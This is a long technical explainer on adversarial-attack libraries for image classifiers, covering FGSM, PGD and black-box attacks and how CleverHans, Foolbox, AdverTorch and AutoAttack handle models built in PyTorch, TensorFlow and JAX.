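# Adversarial attack libraries and framework lock-in: testing models built in different deep-learning frameworks

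## What an attack library needs from a model

An adversarial attack library is a package of reusable methods for finding adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get them wrong. Researchers use these libraries to measure how easily a model fails, and developers use them to train models that fail less easily. Many of the strongest methods start from the rate at which the model's error changes with each element of the input. The framework, the software in which developers build and run the model, computes that rate. The best-known frameworks, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, each have different commands for this, so an attack written for one often cannot test a model built in another, a problem known as framework lock-in.

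An attack can succeed with tiny changes to the input. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the values in a photograph by 0.007 each, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet put the photograph in a different class.

### Budgets, norms and the two aims of an attack

Let x be the input, y its correct label, δ the change to the input, and θ the model's weights. A classifier's loss, L(θ, x, y), rises as the model's output for x moves away from y. An attacker wants a wrong answer and a small δ, but a smaller δ is generally less likely to produce a wrong answer.

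Whether a perturbation δ counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ0 norm counts how many elements changed, the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single element. An attack limited under ℓ∞ can therefore change every pixel slightly, while one limited under ℓ0 can change a few pixels completely. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the tester allows under the chosen norm. A common choice for images is ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The perturbed input x + δ must also be valid, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, every element must stay in that range.

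Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, divide attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the largest error inside it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes any error at all:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model misclassifying x + δ

Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks can both be untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts as success, or targeted at one particular label. For a fixed-budget attack, the tester reports the success rate, which is the share of inputs whose predicted label the attack changed as intended within ε. For a minimum-norm attack, the tester reports the mean or median size of the change to the input. The median is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. None of these figures shows how often the attack succeeds at other budgets.

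*Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) describes finding the smallest perturbation that fools a model as close to impossible in practice, so a failed attack may mean that the model is robust or just that the attack is weak. The paper recommends running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation that any of them finds. It also reports that, at the time, the code for most attacks was either unavailable or available for only one framework. A tester who can run three attacks instead of fifteen because of framework lock-in will tend to overestimate the model's robustness.

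### FGSM and PGD

During training, a framework computes how the loss changes with each weight, and the training program adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A gradient attack instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which lists the rate at which the loss changes with each element of the input. The attack then uses this gradient to change the input to raise the loss.

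The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses the input gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function turns every positive rate into +1 and every negative rate into −1, so each element moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the input, no other change within an ℓ∞ limit of ε could raise it further. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) print the formula without the sign function in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. This gives a different attack, in which the step size varies with the gradient and ε no longer caps the change. Foolbox lists that version separately as the "gradient attack".

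A small linear classifier shows how FGSM works. It has two inputs, weights (2, −1) and no bias, and it gives the positive label when the score 2x₁ − x₂ is above zero. The input (0.4, 0.5), whose true label is positive, scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the classifier labels it correctly. With the standard logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), the gradient with respect to the input is about −0.43 × (2, −1), or (−0.85, 0.43), and its signs are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.15, FGSM therefore moves the input to (0.25, 0.65). The new score is 0.5 − 0.65 = −0.15, so the label changes to negative.

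The same classifier and input have a different smallest adversarial example under each of three norms. Under ℓ∞, each unit of ε lowers the score by 2 + 1 = 3, so the score reaches zero at ε = 0.1 and a minimum-norm attack would stop just past that point. Under ℓ2, the shortest path to the boundary runs along the weight vector and has length 0.3/√5, or about 0.134. Under ℓ1, the smallest change that reaches the boundary lowers x₁ by 0.15 and leaves x₂ unchanged.

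Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that in a linear model with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the sign step shifts the score by εmn, which is 0.15 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.45 in this two-input example. With the same average weight and 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an image from the MNIST set of handwritten digits, an ε below 0.0004 shifts the score just as far. Their own logistic regression model, which told 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25. FGSM finds the worst point in the budget exactly for a model of that kind, but its single step only approximates that point for a deep network, because the network's loss curves.

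Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack, and its update is:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

α is the step size and Π is a projection that moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞, that means clipping each element to within ε of its original value. The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. In the two-input example, the gradient's signs never change, so three steps of 0.05 end at (0.25, 0.65), the same point FGSM reached, and the projection cancels a fourth step. In a deep network, the signs change along the way.

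Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But running PGD for 40 steps from each of 20 starting points requires 800 gradients for one input, compared with one for FGSM.

### Attacks with less access

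Many attacks don't need the model's gradients. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) classifies attacks by the information they need from the target model. Attacks that need less information depend less on which framework the model runs in.

A white-box attack uses the model's internals, normally its input gradient. FGSM and PGD belong here.

A score-based attack needs only the probabilities or scores that the model returns. It can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the score changes. In the two-input classifier, moving x₁ from 0.39 to 0.41 raises the score from 0.28 to 0.32, a slope of 2, which is the first weight. This takes two queries per element, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 elements, so one gradient would take 301,056 queries. Rauber and colleagues therefore warn that Foolbox's numerical-gradient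 attack suits only small inputs. Other methods change all the elements at once in random directions, which gives a rougher estimate.

A decision-based attack uses only the model's predicted label. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts with an input that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise. It then moves along the border between right and wrong answers towards the original image, keeping a step only if the answer stays wrong. On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, its median squared distance from the original was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini & Wagner attack, which both use gradients. An attack can apparently get about as close to the original with labels alone, though each step requires at least one prediction.

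In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a substitute model and then tries it on the target. This works because the same adversarial example often fools several models. The attacker needs some knowledge of the target's training data to train a good substitute, but can build the substitute in whatever framework suits the attack.

The last three kinds of attack avoid the framework problem, but a tester who relies on them alone can overrate a model's robustness. Mądry and colleagues' hardened model for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept about 64% accuracy against transfer attacks but 46% against the strongest white-box attacks, so a tester using only transfer attacks would have overrated it by some 18 percentage points. White-box attacks can mislead too. Brendel and colleagues note that a model with non-differentiable parts can mask its gradients and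 so look robust to these attacks when it isn't. A careful test therefore uses both kinds, and the white-box attacks depend on the framework.

### What a framework does

*TensorFlow Eager* (Agrawal, Modi and colleagues, 2019) observes that most frameworks combine a set of primitive operations, such as matrix multiplication, with a way to differentiate whatever a programmer composes from them. They do this by automatic differentiation. The framework records the operations that lead from the input to the loss, then works backward through the record, applying the chain rule at each operation. This backward order is efficient when there are many inputs and one output, as there are in an attack. A single backward pass gives the rate of change of the loss with respect to each of the 150,528 elements of that colour image.

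Frameworks have differed in when they record the computation. In early TensorFlow, as in Theano and Caffe, the programmer described the whole computation as a static graph before running data through it. Knowing the graph in advance let the framework optimise it and made the model easier to deploy, but static graphs were hard to debug and awkward for models whose structure depends on the data. In eager execution, each operation runs as soon as the program reaches it, and the framework builds a temporary record as it goes. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) showed in *PyTorch* that an eager framework could run about as fast as the static ones, and TensorFlow switched to eager execution in version 2.

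The switch also affected attack code. In a static-graph framework, an attack adds more operations to the graph. In CleverHans 2.1.0, a library for the older TensorFlow, calling FGSM returned a symbolic object that had to be evaluated to produce an adversarial example. In an eager framework, PGD is an ordinary loop that computes actual values at every step. Moving an attack from one style to the other generally means rewriting it, even between two versions of TensorFlow.

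### Three interfaces to the same gradient

Now that PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all execute eagerly, one might expect the same attack code to serve all three. The gradient commands prevent it. Suppose that `loss(x)` runs the model on x and returns the loss. The input gradient `g` then takes the following code:

```python
# PyTorch
x.requires_grad_()
loss(x).backward()
g = x.grad

# TensorFlow
with tf.GradientTape() as tape:
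    tape.watch(x)
    value = loss(x)
g = tape.gradient(value, x)

# JAX
g = jax.grad(loss)(x)
```

In PyTorch, the programmer marks the input, and `backward()` stores the gradient in one of the input's attributes. Each call adds to the value already there, according to PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.backward* page, so a PGD loop that never clears it will step along the sum of the current and past gradients. TensorFlow records operations on a "tape", which by default follows the trainable weights and ignores an ordinary input, because it is usually used for training. TensorFlow's *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation* shows that the gradient of such an input is `None` unless the programmer calls `watch` on it. In JAX, the programmer passes a function to `jax.grad`, which returns another function that computes the gradient, as JAX's *Automatic differentiation* guide explains, without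 the programmer marking the input or handling a tape.

To compute gradients, an attack written for JAX needs a function it can transform, while one written for PyTorch needs a tensor it can mark. In their paper on *EagerPy*, a layer that translates between the frameworks, Rauber, Bethge and Brendel (2020) call this the most difficult part to unify. Smaller mismatches are tedious to handle. For example, PyTorch's `sum` is `reduce_sum` in TensorFlow, and its `dim` argument is `axis`.

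Converting the data is not enough either. All three frameworks can exchange arrays with NumPy, Python's standard package for numerical work, but the exchange keeps only the numbers and loses the record of how they were computed. In an example from TensorFlow's guide, the code squares some values in TensorFlow, averages them in NumPy, and returns to TensorFlow for a last averaging step. The answer is right, but the gradient is `None`. Calling a PyTorch model in the middle of a TensorFlow computation would lose the gradient in the same way.

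New work is concentrating on fewer frameworks. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) makes PyTorch the sole backend for a library that defines more than 400 model architectures, ending support for TensorFlow and for Flax, a neural-network library built on JAX. Google's *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* commits to maintaining TensorFlow but recommends Keras 3, JAX and PyTorch for new work in generative AI. An attack library that supports only PyTorch can therefore test a larger share of new models than it once could. TensorFlow models already in service still need testing, but less new attack code will probably be written for them.

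### Missing gradients and mismatched interfaces

A white-box attack needs access to a model's gradients through an interface that its code can call. A PyTorch classifier has gradients, but an attack written for TensorFlow cannot call the PyTorch interface to get them. A model wrapper can solve this without altering the model, by giving models from different frameworks the same interface towards an attack.

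A wrapper cannot pass on gradients that the underlying model does not provide. A model behind a web service gives the tester only its outputs, but gradients may be unavailable even to a tester who has all the weights. Integers are not differentiable, so TensorFlow returns no gradient for a calculation that passes through them. The gradient of TensorFlow's contrast-adjustment function for images could be implemented but hasn't been, so requesting it raises an error. Models converted to run on phones can also be in a format that supports prediction but not differentiation. In these cases, the tester has to rebuild the model in a differentiable form, estimate the gradients from its scores, or use attacks that don't need gradients.

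## CleverHans and the PyTorch libraries: attacks written for one framework

Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and other researchers released CleverHans in September 2016 as a library for one framework, TensorFlow, with a single attack, FGSM. They named it after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the reactions of people nearby. They wanted a standard set of attacks because results from different attack code are hard to compare. If one team's model keeps 60% accuracy under attack and another's keeps 40%, the first model may be more robust, or the first team may have written a weaker attack. Using the same code with the same settings rules out the second explanation.

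Small choices in an attack's code can change a model's measured accuracy under attack. In CleverHans 2.1.0, FGSM moves the input away from the model's own prediction unless the tester supplies the true label. If the model had already misclassified the input, the attack can push the prediction back to the correct class, which raises the measured accuracy.

PGD can also be interpreted in more than one way. In the CleverHans GitHub discussion *Bug in ProjectedGradientDescent implementation?*, users disagreed over whether PGD should divide the gradient by its length before each step. One pointed out that Mądry's laboratory does this in its own library. Another replied that projected gradient descent, strictly defined, has no such division. The division makes no difference under ℓ∞, because the sign function discards the gradient's length, but it can matter a lot under ℓ2. With a step size of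 0.1 and a gradient of length 0.01, the normalised attack moves the input by 0.1 and the unnormalised one by 0.001. A tester could compensate by changing the step size for each input, but two papers that both report "PGD, step size 0.1" may describe attacks of very different strength.

### How an attack became part of a TensorFlow graph

In CleverHans 2.1.0, every attack is a subclass of `Attack` and reaches the network through a `Model` object, which provides the network's class probabilities, its logits (the scores that the last layer turns into probabilities) and its hidden layers. The documentation in the *model module* describes this as a way to free the core code from any particular neural-network package, such as Keras. A tester could wrap a network built with Keras, another layer library on top of TensorFlow, or plain TensorFlow operations, and every attack would accept it.

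But `Model` returns symbolic tensors, which describe a calculation in TensorFlow's graph and hold no numbers yet. Running FGSM therefore looks like this:

```python
# CleverHans 2.1.0 with TensorFlow 1
x = tf.placeholder(tf.float32, shape=(None, 28, 28, 1))
attack = FastGradientMethod(model, sess=sess)
x_adv = attack.generate(x, eps=0.3)              # extends the graph
result = sess.run(x_adv, feed_dict={x: images})  # computes values
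```

The placeholder stands for images that the tester will supply later. `generate` takes the model's symbolic probabilities, adds the loss to the graph, and uses TensorFlow to add the operations that compute the input gradient. It then adds the sign step and returns another symbolic tensor, which the last line evaluates in a TensorFlow session.

An iterative attack makes the graph longer. The basic iterative method repeats FGSM in small steps, using an ordinary Python loop. The loop runs while TensorFlow is building the graph, so the default of ten iterations adds ten consecutive FGSM steps. A tester needs a new graph to change the number of iterations but can reuse the old one to change ε. For testers who pass in NumPy arrays, the `generate_np` method described in CleverHans' *attacks module* builds, stores and reuses graphs automatically, and it warns about inefficiency once it has stored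 ten.

A PyTorch model does not work with this design because it cannot supply nodes for a TensorFlow graph. The `Attack` class raises an error if the tester names any backend other than TensorFlow. An earlier version of CleverHans also accepted Theano, but the developers scheduled that support for removal in November 2017.

Papernot and colleagues' report on version 2.1.0 describes eleven attacks, ten of which need the model's gradients. The exception, SPSA, estimates a gradient from the model's outputs. SPSA could in principle test a model from any framework, but not in CleverHans, where its code also took symbolic inputs and built a TensorFlow graph. So the lock-in came partly from how the developers wrote the library, not only from the attacks' need for gradients.

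### Version numbers as part of a result

Changing an attack's code can change benchmark results, even when users' programs still work. Many software projects number their releases MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH and raise only the last number for a bug fix that leaves those programs working. CleverHans requires a new major version if the fix changes benchmark results, even if every user's program still runs.

The rule mattered within months. CleverHans' *Releases* page attributes the jump from 0.1 to 1.0.0 to two bugs. One had made both training and attacks less effective, and the other could overstate a model's accuracy, so both could distort comparisons between old and new results. Version 3.0.0 made many attacks stronger, and its release note warns against comparing 2.x results with 3.x results.

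The developers don't seem to have applied the rule every time. Version 3.0.1 fixed one bug involving PGD's ε argument, which sets the size of the budget, and another involving SPSA's early-stopping threshold. Either fix could plausibly change a measured success rate, but the developers raised only the patch number. Papers should therefore give the full version number.

### Version 4 and its separate implementations

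The developers released CleverHans 4.0.0 on 24 July 2021, according to the *cleverhans* page of Snyk, a software-security company. This version supports PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow 2. It drops support for TensorFlow 1, but the old code is still in a separate directory of the repository.

Version 4 has separate attack code for each of the three frameworks, so no single FGSM function works on all three kinds of model. According to the library's README, which the open-source index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, each framework has its own subdirectory. To run the Carlini & Wagner attack on a TensorFlow model, for example, a tester imports a function written in TensorFlow from `cleverhans.tf2.attacks`. The PyTorch version is a different function in a different directory.

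This works well for testers when the attack exists in their model's framework, because the code can use that framework's gradient commands directly, without a translation layer. But it means more work for the developers. They would have to write and test 33 implementations to offer all eleven attacks from the 2.1.0 report in all three frameworks. If they wrote each attack once and added three model wrappers, they would need only 14 pieces of code. A twelfth attack would then take one more implementation instead of three. The README lists PyTorch as the priority for new attacks, so JAX and TensorFlow users may never get some of them.

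Corrections multiply in the same way. One user reported to CleverHans that its TensorFlow 2 version of the Carlini & Wagner attack ignores the tester's choice between a targeted and an untargeted attack, and instead runs a targeted attack whenever the tester supplies labels. If a tester supplied the correct labels for an untargeted attack, the code would use them as targets and steer the model towards the right answers. The attack would fail, and the model would look robust. Another user found that the same function stops with an error when the tester supplies labels, unless the batch size equals the number of inputs. This second bug is less dangerous because the error message alerts the tester to the problem.

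Neither report shows whether the PyTorch version has the same fault, so someone has to read that code separately, and fixing one version does not fix the other. In May 2024, CleverHans' *Pull requests* page listed seven unmerged proposed changes. Two of them fix the TensorFlow 2 Carlini & Wagner attack, and the older of these had been waiting since October 2021. The repository's automated workflows test the PyTorch attacks, but for JAX and TensorFlow 2 they cover only the tutorials.

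The CleverHans README includes a suggested sentence for papers that report a benchmark. The sentence gives the CleverHans version, the attack, the norm and ε, but not the framework. In 2018 those details identified one program. Since version 4 they can refer to as many as three, which may have different bugs, and this weakens the library's original purpose.

### AdverTorch

A group at Borealis AI, the research laboratory of the Royal Bank of Canada, wrote its attacks for PyTorch alone. When the group began work on robustness in 2017, it had two libraries to choose from, CleverHans and Foolbox. The laboratory recalls that CleverHans worked only with TensorFlow and that newcomers found attacks in static-graph code hard to follow. Foolbox accepted PyTorch models, but it attacked one image at a time and did not yet include PGD or the Carlini & Wagner attack.

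Their own library, AdverTorch, divides an attack into three parts, as Ding, Wang and Jin (2019), in *advertorch v0.1*, explain. `predict` is the function under attack, `loss_fn` is the loss to raise, and `perturb` is the method that changes the input. FGSM takes two lines to call:

```python
# AdverTorch with PyTorch
attack = GradientSignAttack(model, eps=0.3)
result = attack.perturb(images, labels)
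```

Inside `perturb`, the code runs the model, computes the loss, calls `backward()`, and adds ε times the sign of the gradient to the input. It uses no placeholder or session, and a researcher can stop the program at any of these lines and look at the numbers.

The division into parts also makes the attacks easy to adapt. PGD raises the classification loss, while AdverTorch's `FastFeatureAttack` tries to make a hidden layer respond to one image as it would to another. Both use the same iterative code, but in `FastFeatureAttack`, `predict` returns the hidden layer's values and the loss measures their distance from the values to imitate. A researcher could attack two models at once by having `predict` return both outputs and writing a loss that combines them. The iterative code doesn't depend on the task, but it does depend on PyTorch because it calls PyTorch's gradient commands.

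Speed mattered to the group because they wanted to train models on adversarial examples, which requires running an attack on every batch of training data. Their MNIST example uses 40 PGD steps, so one pass through the 60,000 training images requires 2.4 million input gradients. With batches of 100, the program makes 24,000 gradient calls, and a graphics processor handles the images in each batch in parallel. A library that takes one image at a time would make 2.4 million calls. Such a library was clearly a poor fit for training, though RBC Borealis gives no timings, so the size of the speedup is unknown.

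AdverTorch also helps with models whose gradients are missing or useless. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to choose how to change the image. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, keeps the rounding when the model makes its prediction but replaces it with a smooth function when the framework computes the gradient. The simplest replacement is the identity function, which treats the rounded pixel as if it were the original. AdverTorch provides a wrapper that makes this replacement in one line. The gradient is approximate, but it is often good enough to show that the defence hid the model's weakness without removing it.

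AdverTorch reimplemented attacks that already existed in other libraries, and its developers compared some of them with the versions in Foolbox and CleverHans. According to the AdverTorch README, `FastFeatureAttack` and the Jacobian saliency map attack, which picks out the most influential pixels, matched one version of CleverHans but not a later one. The developers marked those two tests as skipped while they investigated. The README also lists TensorFlow support as planned.

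The version rule is looser than in CleverHans. Ding and colleagues ask researchers to report the major and minor version numbers along with the attack's settings, but a compatible bug fix changes only the patch number. Two researchers can therefore report the same version even if they ran different code.

### Torchattacks, AutoAttack and RobustBench

Torchattacks, another PyTorch library, is simpler still because it assumes a standard image classifier. The model must return exactly one list of class scores per image, as most models in PyTorch's own image library do. A model with several outputs needs a small wrapper. According to the torchattacks documentation, some operations on graphics processors give slightly different results from run to run. A tester who wants identical adversarial examples each time has to fix the random seed and turn on PyTorch's deterministic mode.

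Both libraries leave the tester to choose an attack and its settings, and a poor choice makes a model look more robust than it is. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to remove most of that choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings: two forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, a minimum-norm white-box attack called FAB, and a score-based attack called Square Attack. The tester supplies only the model, the norm and ε. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from published papers. In all but one case, they found lower accuracy under attack than the paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. These results are good evidence for the concern that led to CleverHans.

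AutoAttack is written in PyTorch but includes adapters for TensorFlow 1 and 2. Each adapter uses TensorFlow to compute the loss and its gradient, then passes the numbers to PyTorch. This loses TensorFlow's record of the computation, which does no harm because PGD needs only the gradient's values to take its next step.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and other researchers launched later in 2020, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It sets three conditions for a model:

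- Its gradients with respect to the input must generally not be zero.
- It must give the same output every time for the same input.
- It must not run an optimisation loop while making a prediction.

These conditions exclude models that white-box attacks can't test reliably. A randomised model's gradient, for example, changes from one call to the next, and an attack may fail because of the noise. The conditions don't mention a framework, but RobustBench's evaluation code and its collection of downloadable models both use PyTorch. A team with a JAX model must do extra work before using either.

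### How much PyTorch's dominance helps

The best argument for a PyTorch-only library is that most of its likely users already work in PyTorch. Hugging Face's move to using PyTorch exclusively and the priority CleverHans gives to PyTorch attacks both strengthen this argument. Framework lock-in is hardly a problem any more for a researcher who trains a classifier in PyTorch and wants to compare it with others on RobustBench.

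Framework lock-in is still a problem for teams that use JAX and companies still running older TensorFlow models. They can use CleverHans 4 if it has the attack they need. Its README lists JAX 0.2 and TensorFlow 2.4 as the tested versions, so they may have to set up an old software environment. They can also write an adapter like AutoAttack's, which requires PyTorch and the model's own framework on the same machine and moves data between them at every step. A transfer attack from a PyTorch substitute model takes less work but may miss weaknesses that a white-box attack would find.

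The remaining option is to rebuild the model in PyTorch and copy the weights. This makes every PyTorch attack available, but small mistakes are easy to make. TensorFlow usually stores an image's colour channels last and PyTorch usually stores them first, so the weights of each convolutional layer need reordering. Some defaults also differ. In batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, Keras adds 0.001 to the variance and PyTorch adds 0.00001. A copy with the wrong constant may still predict the same label for nearly every test image, even though its scores and gradients differ from the original's. The tester should compare the two models' scores on the same inputs, then run the adversarial examples through the original model to check that they fool it too.

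## Foolbox: from a NumPy interface to native tensors

Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge of the University of Tübingen released Foolbox in 2017 so that testers could run the same attacks on models from different frameworks. They complained that attack code was scarce and that two implementations of the same attack often differed in so many details that nobody could compare their results directly.

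CleverHans built each attack into TensorFlow's graph. Foolbox's developers instead wrote their attacks in NumPy and used each framework only to run the model and compute its gradients. The same attack could then work on models built in different frameworks, but it ran slowly. In 2020 the developers rewrote the whole library to remove the NumPy step.

### Criteria, distances and model wrappers

Foolbox separates the attack from the model, the distance measure and the "criterion", which defines what counts as success. By default, any wrong label counts. A tester can instead require a particular label, or require that the original label drop out of the model's top five, usually without changing the attack's code. Some attacks work only with certain criteria.

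Foolbox divides every change to an input by the range of values the model accepts before measuring distance. A change of 8 in a model that takes pixels from 0 to 255 counts the same as a change of about 0.031 in a model that takes pixels from 0 to 1. Models from different frameworks often use different ranges, so their distances would not otherwise be comparable.

The attacks in the 2017 design search for the smallest change that meets the criterion. Even with FGSM, the tester doesn't choose ε. Foolbox's version searches for the smallest step that changes the label, and on the two-input classifier with weights (2, −1) it stops just past ε = 0.1. Rauber and colleagues define a model's robustness as the average size of these smallest changes over many inputs, so two teams can compare models without first agreeing on a perturbation budget.

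Foolbox handles differences between frameworks through model wrappers. The documentation for Foolbox 2.0 lists eight, covering TensorFlow (static and eager), PyTorch, Keras, Theano, Lasagne and two interfaces to MXNet. They all take and return NumPy arrays. An attack calls `forward` to get the model's logits and `gradient` to get the gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the input.

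For attacks that use a different loss, the wrapper has a `backward` method. Suppose a model returns three logits and the attack is trying to raise the second above the first. Its loss is the second logit minus the first, so its derivatives with respect to the three logits are (−1, 1, 0). The attack passes those numbers to `backward`, and the framework applies the chain rule from the logits back to the pixels. The attack itself does not use the framework's record of the computation, but whoever writes it has to work out the derivatives of the loss by hand.

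To support a new framework, Foolbox needs one new wrapper, which its existing attacks can then use. According to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*, the developers added JAX support in version 2.1.0 with one new class. CleverHans 4, by contrast, needs a separate JAX version of every attack.

### One PGD step through NumPy

PGD was missing from the 2017 paper and arrived in version 1.2.0. The website mlcodepatterns, which collects code changes from open-source projects, has a copy of Foolbox's PyTorch wrapper from May 2019. With the model on a graphics processor (GPU), one PGD step through that wrapper goes as follows:

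1. The attack starts with the current image as a NumPy array in the computer's main memory.
2. The wrapper converts the array to a PyTorch tensor and copies it to the GPU.
3. PyTorch runs the model, computes the loss and works backward to the input gradient, all on the GPU.
4. The wrapper copies the predictions and the gradient back to main memory and converts them to NumPy arrays.
5. NumPy takes the sign of the gradient, adds the step to the image and clips the result to the budget, using the ordinary processor (CPU).

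The next step starts by copying the new image to the GPU again. Converting to NumPy discards PyTorch's record of the computation, but this does no more harm here than in AutoAttack's TensorFlow adapter.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 0.6 megabytes at four bytes per value. Each step sends one image to the GPU and brings back a gradient of the same size, so it moves about 1.2 megabytes. Forty steps on each of 1,000 images would move about 48 gigabytes, which would take only about five seconds over a connection that carries 10 gigabytes a second.

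For a large network, then, copying was probably not the main slowdown. Foolbox 1 attacked one image at a time, which left much of the GPU idle. Version 2.0.0 added batch support to almost all the attacks, but the inputs and outputs were still NumPy arrays.

### Attacks without gradients

A revised version of the 2017 paper lists nine gradient-based, three score-based and eight decision-based attacks. Eleven of the 20 needed no gradients, so the complaint that attack libraries offer only white-box attacks was never true of Foolbox.

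However, this count makes the black-box side look stronger than it is. Five of the eight decision-based attacks add random noise, blur the image or reduce its contrast until the label changes. Another replays images that the tester made elsewhere. Only the Boundary Attack and the Pointwise Attack actively search for a small perturbation using labels alone. The Pointwise Attack tries to change as few pixels as possible. One score-based attack just sets single pixels to black or white, and another estimates gradients numerically, which is practical only for small inputs.

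The complaint about a narrow range of tasks fits Foolbox better. Every built-in criterion concerns a class label or its probability. Testers can write their own criteria, but the design has no obvious way to handle object detection or translation models.

### CompositeModel

A tester can also run white-box attacks on a model that has no usable gradients if another model supplies them. Foolbox's `CompositeModel`, added in version 0.6, combines two wrapped models, taking predictions from the model under test and gradients from a substitute. Because both wrappers use NumPy arrays, the two models can come from different frameworks, as long as they accept the same inputs and return the same classes. For example, a tester could use a PyTorch substitute to attack a Theano model.

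Unlike an ordinary transfer attack, an attack through `CompositeModel` checks the target's predictions as it runs. Suppose the two-input classifier's gradients are unavailable and the tester has a substitute with weights (1.5, −0.5). The substitute gives the input (0.4, 0.5) a score of 0.35, and FGSM needs an ε of 0.175 to bring that to zero. A transfer attack that stopped there would fool the target, but with a larger change than necessary. The `CompositeModel` attack uses the same gradient direction but stops when the target's label changes, just past the true minimum of ε = 0.1.

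A worse substitute makes the result less accurate. With weights (1.5, 0.5), the attack follows the substitute's gradient and lowers both inputs. Lowering the second input raises the target's score, so the label changes only past ε = 0.3, and the tester would report a smallest change three times the true value. Because the target itself classifies every candidate, a bad substitute can make the target look more robust than it is but can't produce a false success.

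Version 1.3.0 introduced `ModelWithEstimatedGradients` for testers without a substitute. It estimates the missing gradient from the model's outputs, so PGD can run on a model that returns only scores, though the attack then needs many more predictions.

### The rewrite on EagerPy

By 2020, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all executed operations eagerly, so Foolbox's developers no longer needed NumPy as a common interface. They could run the attack's own arithmetic in the model's framework, and they wrote EagerPy to translate the commands. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting library, Foolbox 3, for which the developers rewrote every attack from scratch.

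EagerPy defines a general tensor class, with a version for each framework. An EagerPy tensor holds a reference to the framework's own tensor, the "native" tensor, and leaves it where it is, on the GPU if that is where the model runs. When an attack calls `x.sum()`, EagerPy calls `sum` in PyTorch or `reduce_sum` in TensorFlow. A function for the ℓ2 norm is short:

```python
import eagerpy as ep

def norm(x):
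    x = ep.astensor(x)                    # wrap the native tensor
    return x.square().sum().sqrt().raw    # unwrap the answer
```

Given the tensor (1, 2, 3), the function returns √14, about 3.742, as a tensor in the same framework as the input, whether PyTorch or TensorFlow.

Gradients took more work. Rauber and colleagues copied JAX's functional approach and rebuilt it on top of PyTorch's and TensorFlow's own gradient commands, which the attack's author never sees:

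```python
x = ep.astensor(torch.tensor([1., 2., 3.]))

def loss_fn(x):
    return x.square().sum()

value, gradient = ep.value_and_grad(loss_fn, x)
```

The value is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The derivative of each square is twice the number, so the gradient is (2, 4, 6). If the first line creates a TensorFlow or JAX tensor instead, the rest of the code gives the same numbers without any changes.

With these pieces, the core of a PGD step looks like this, where `x0` is the original image:

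```python
_, g = ep.value_and_grad(loss_fn, x)
x = x + alpha * g.sign()
x = x0 + ep.clip(x - x0, -eps, eps)    # stay inside the budget
x = ep.clip(x, 0, 1)                   # keep the pixels valid
```

The whole attack runs in the model's own framework, so the image and its gradient can stay on the GPU throughout. An attack with an unusual loss also no longer needs a hand-derived gradient, because the framework differentiates the loss together with the model.

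The rewrite also changed what an attack returns. The old Foolbox searched for the smallest perturbation and guaranteed that the result was adversarial. The prototype of the new version, *foolbox-native*, dropped that guarantee, so testers had to check the result themselves. In Foolbox 3, the tester can pass a list of perturbation budgets (ε), and the attack reports which images fooled the model at each one. Rauber and colleagues' example on the package's page runs PGD at eight values of ε from 0 to 1 to show how the success rate grows with the budget.

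### Tests that compare the frameworks

Translating commands between frameworks requires matching their behavior as well as their names. For example, PyTorch and NumPy both have a standard deviation function called `std`, but for (1, 2, 3), PyTorch returns 1 by default and NumPy returns about 0.816, because PyTorch divides by n − 1 and NumPy divides by n. An attack that used `std` through a translation that matched only the name would behave differently in each framework.

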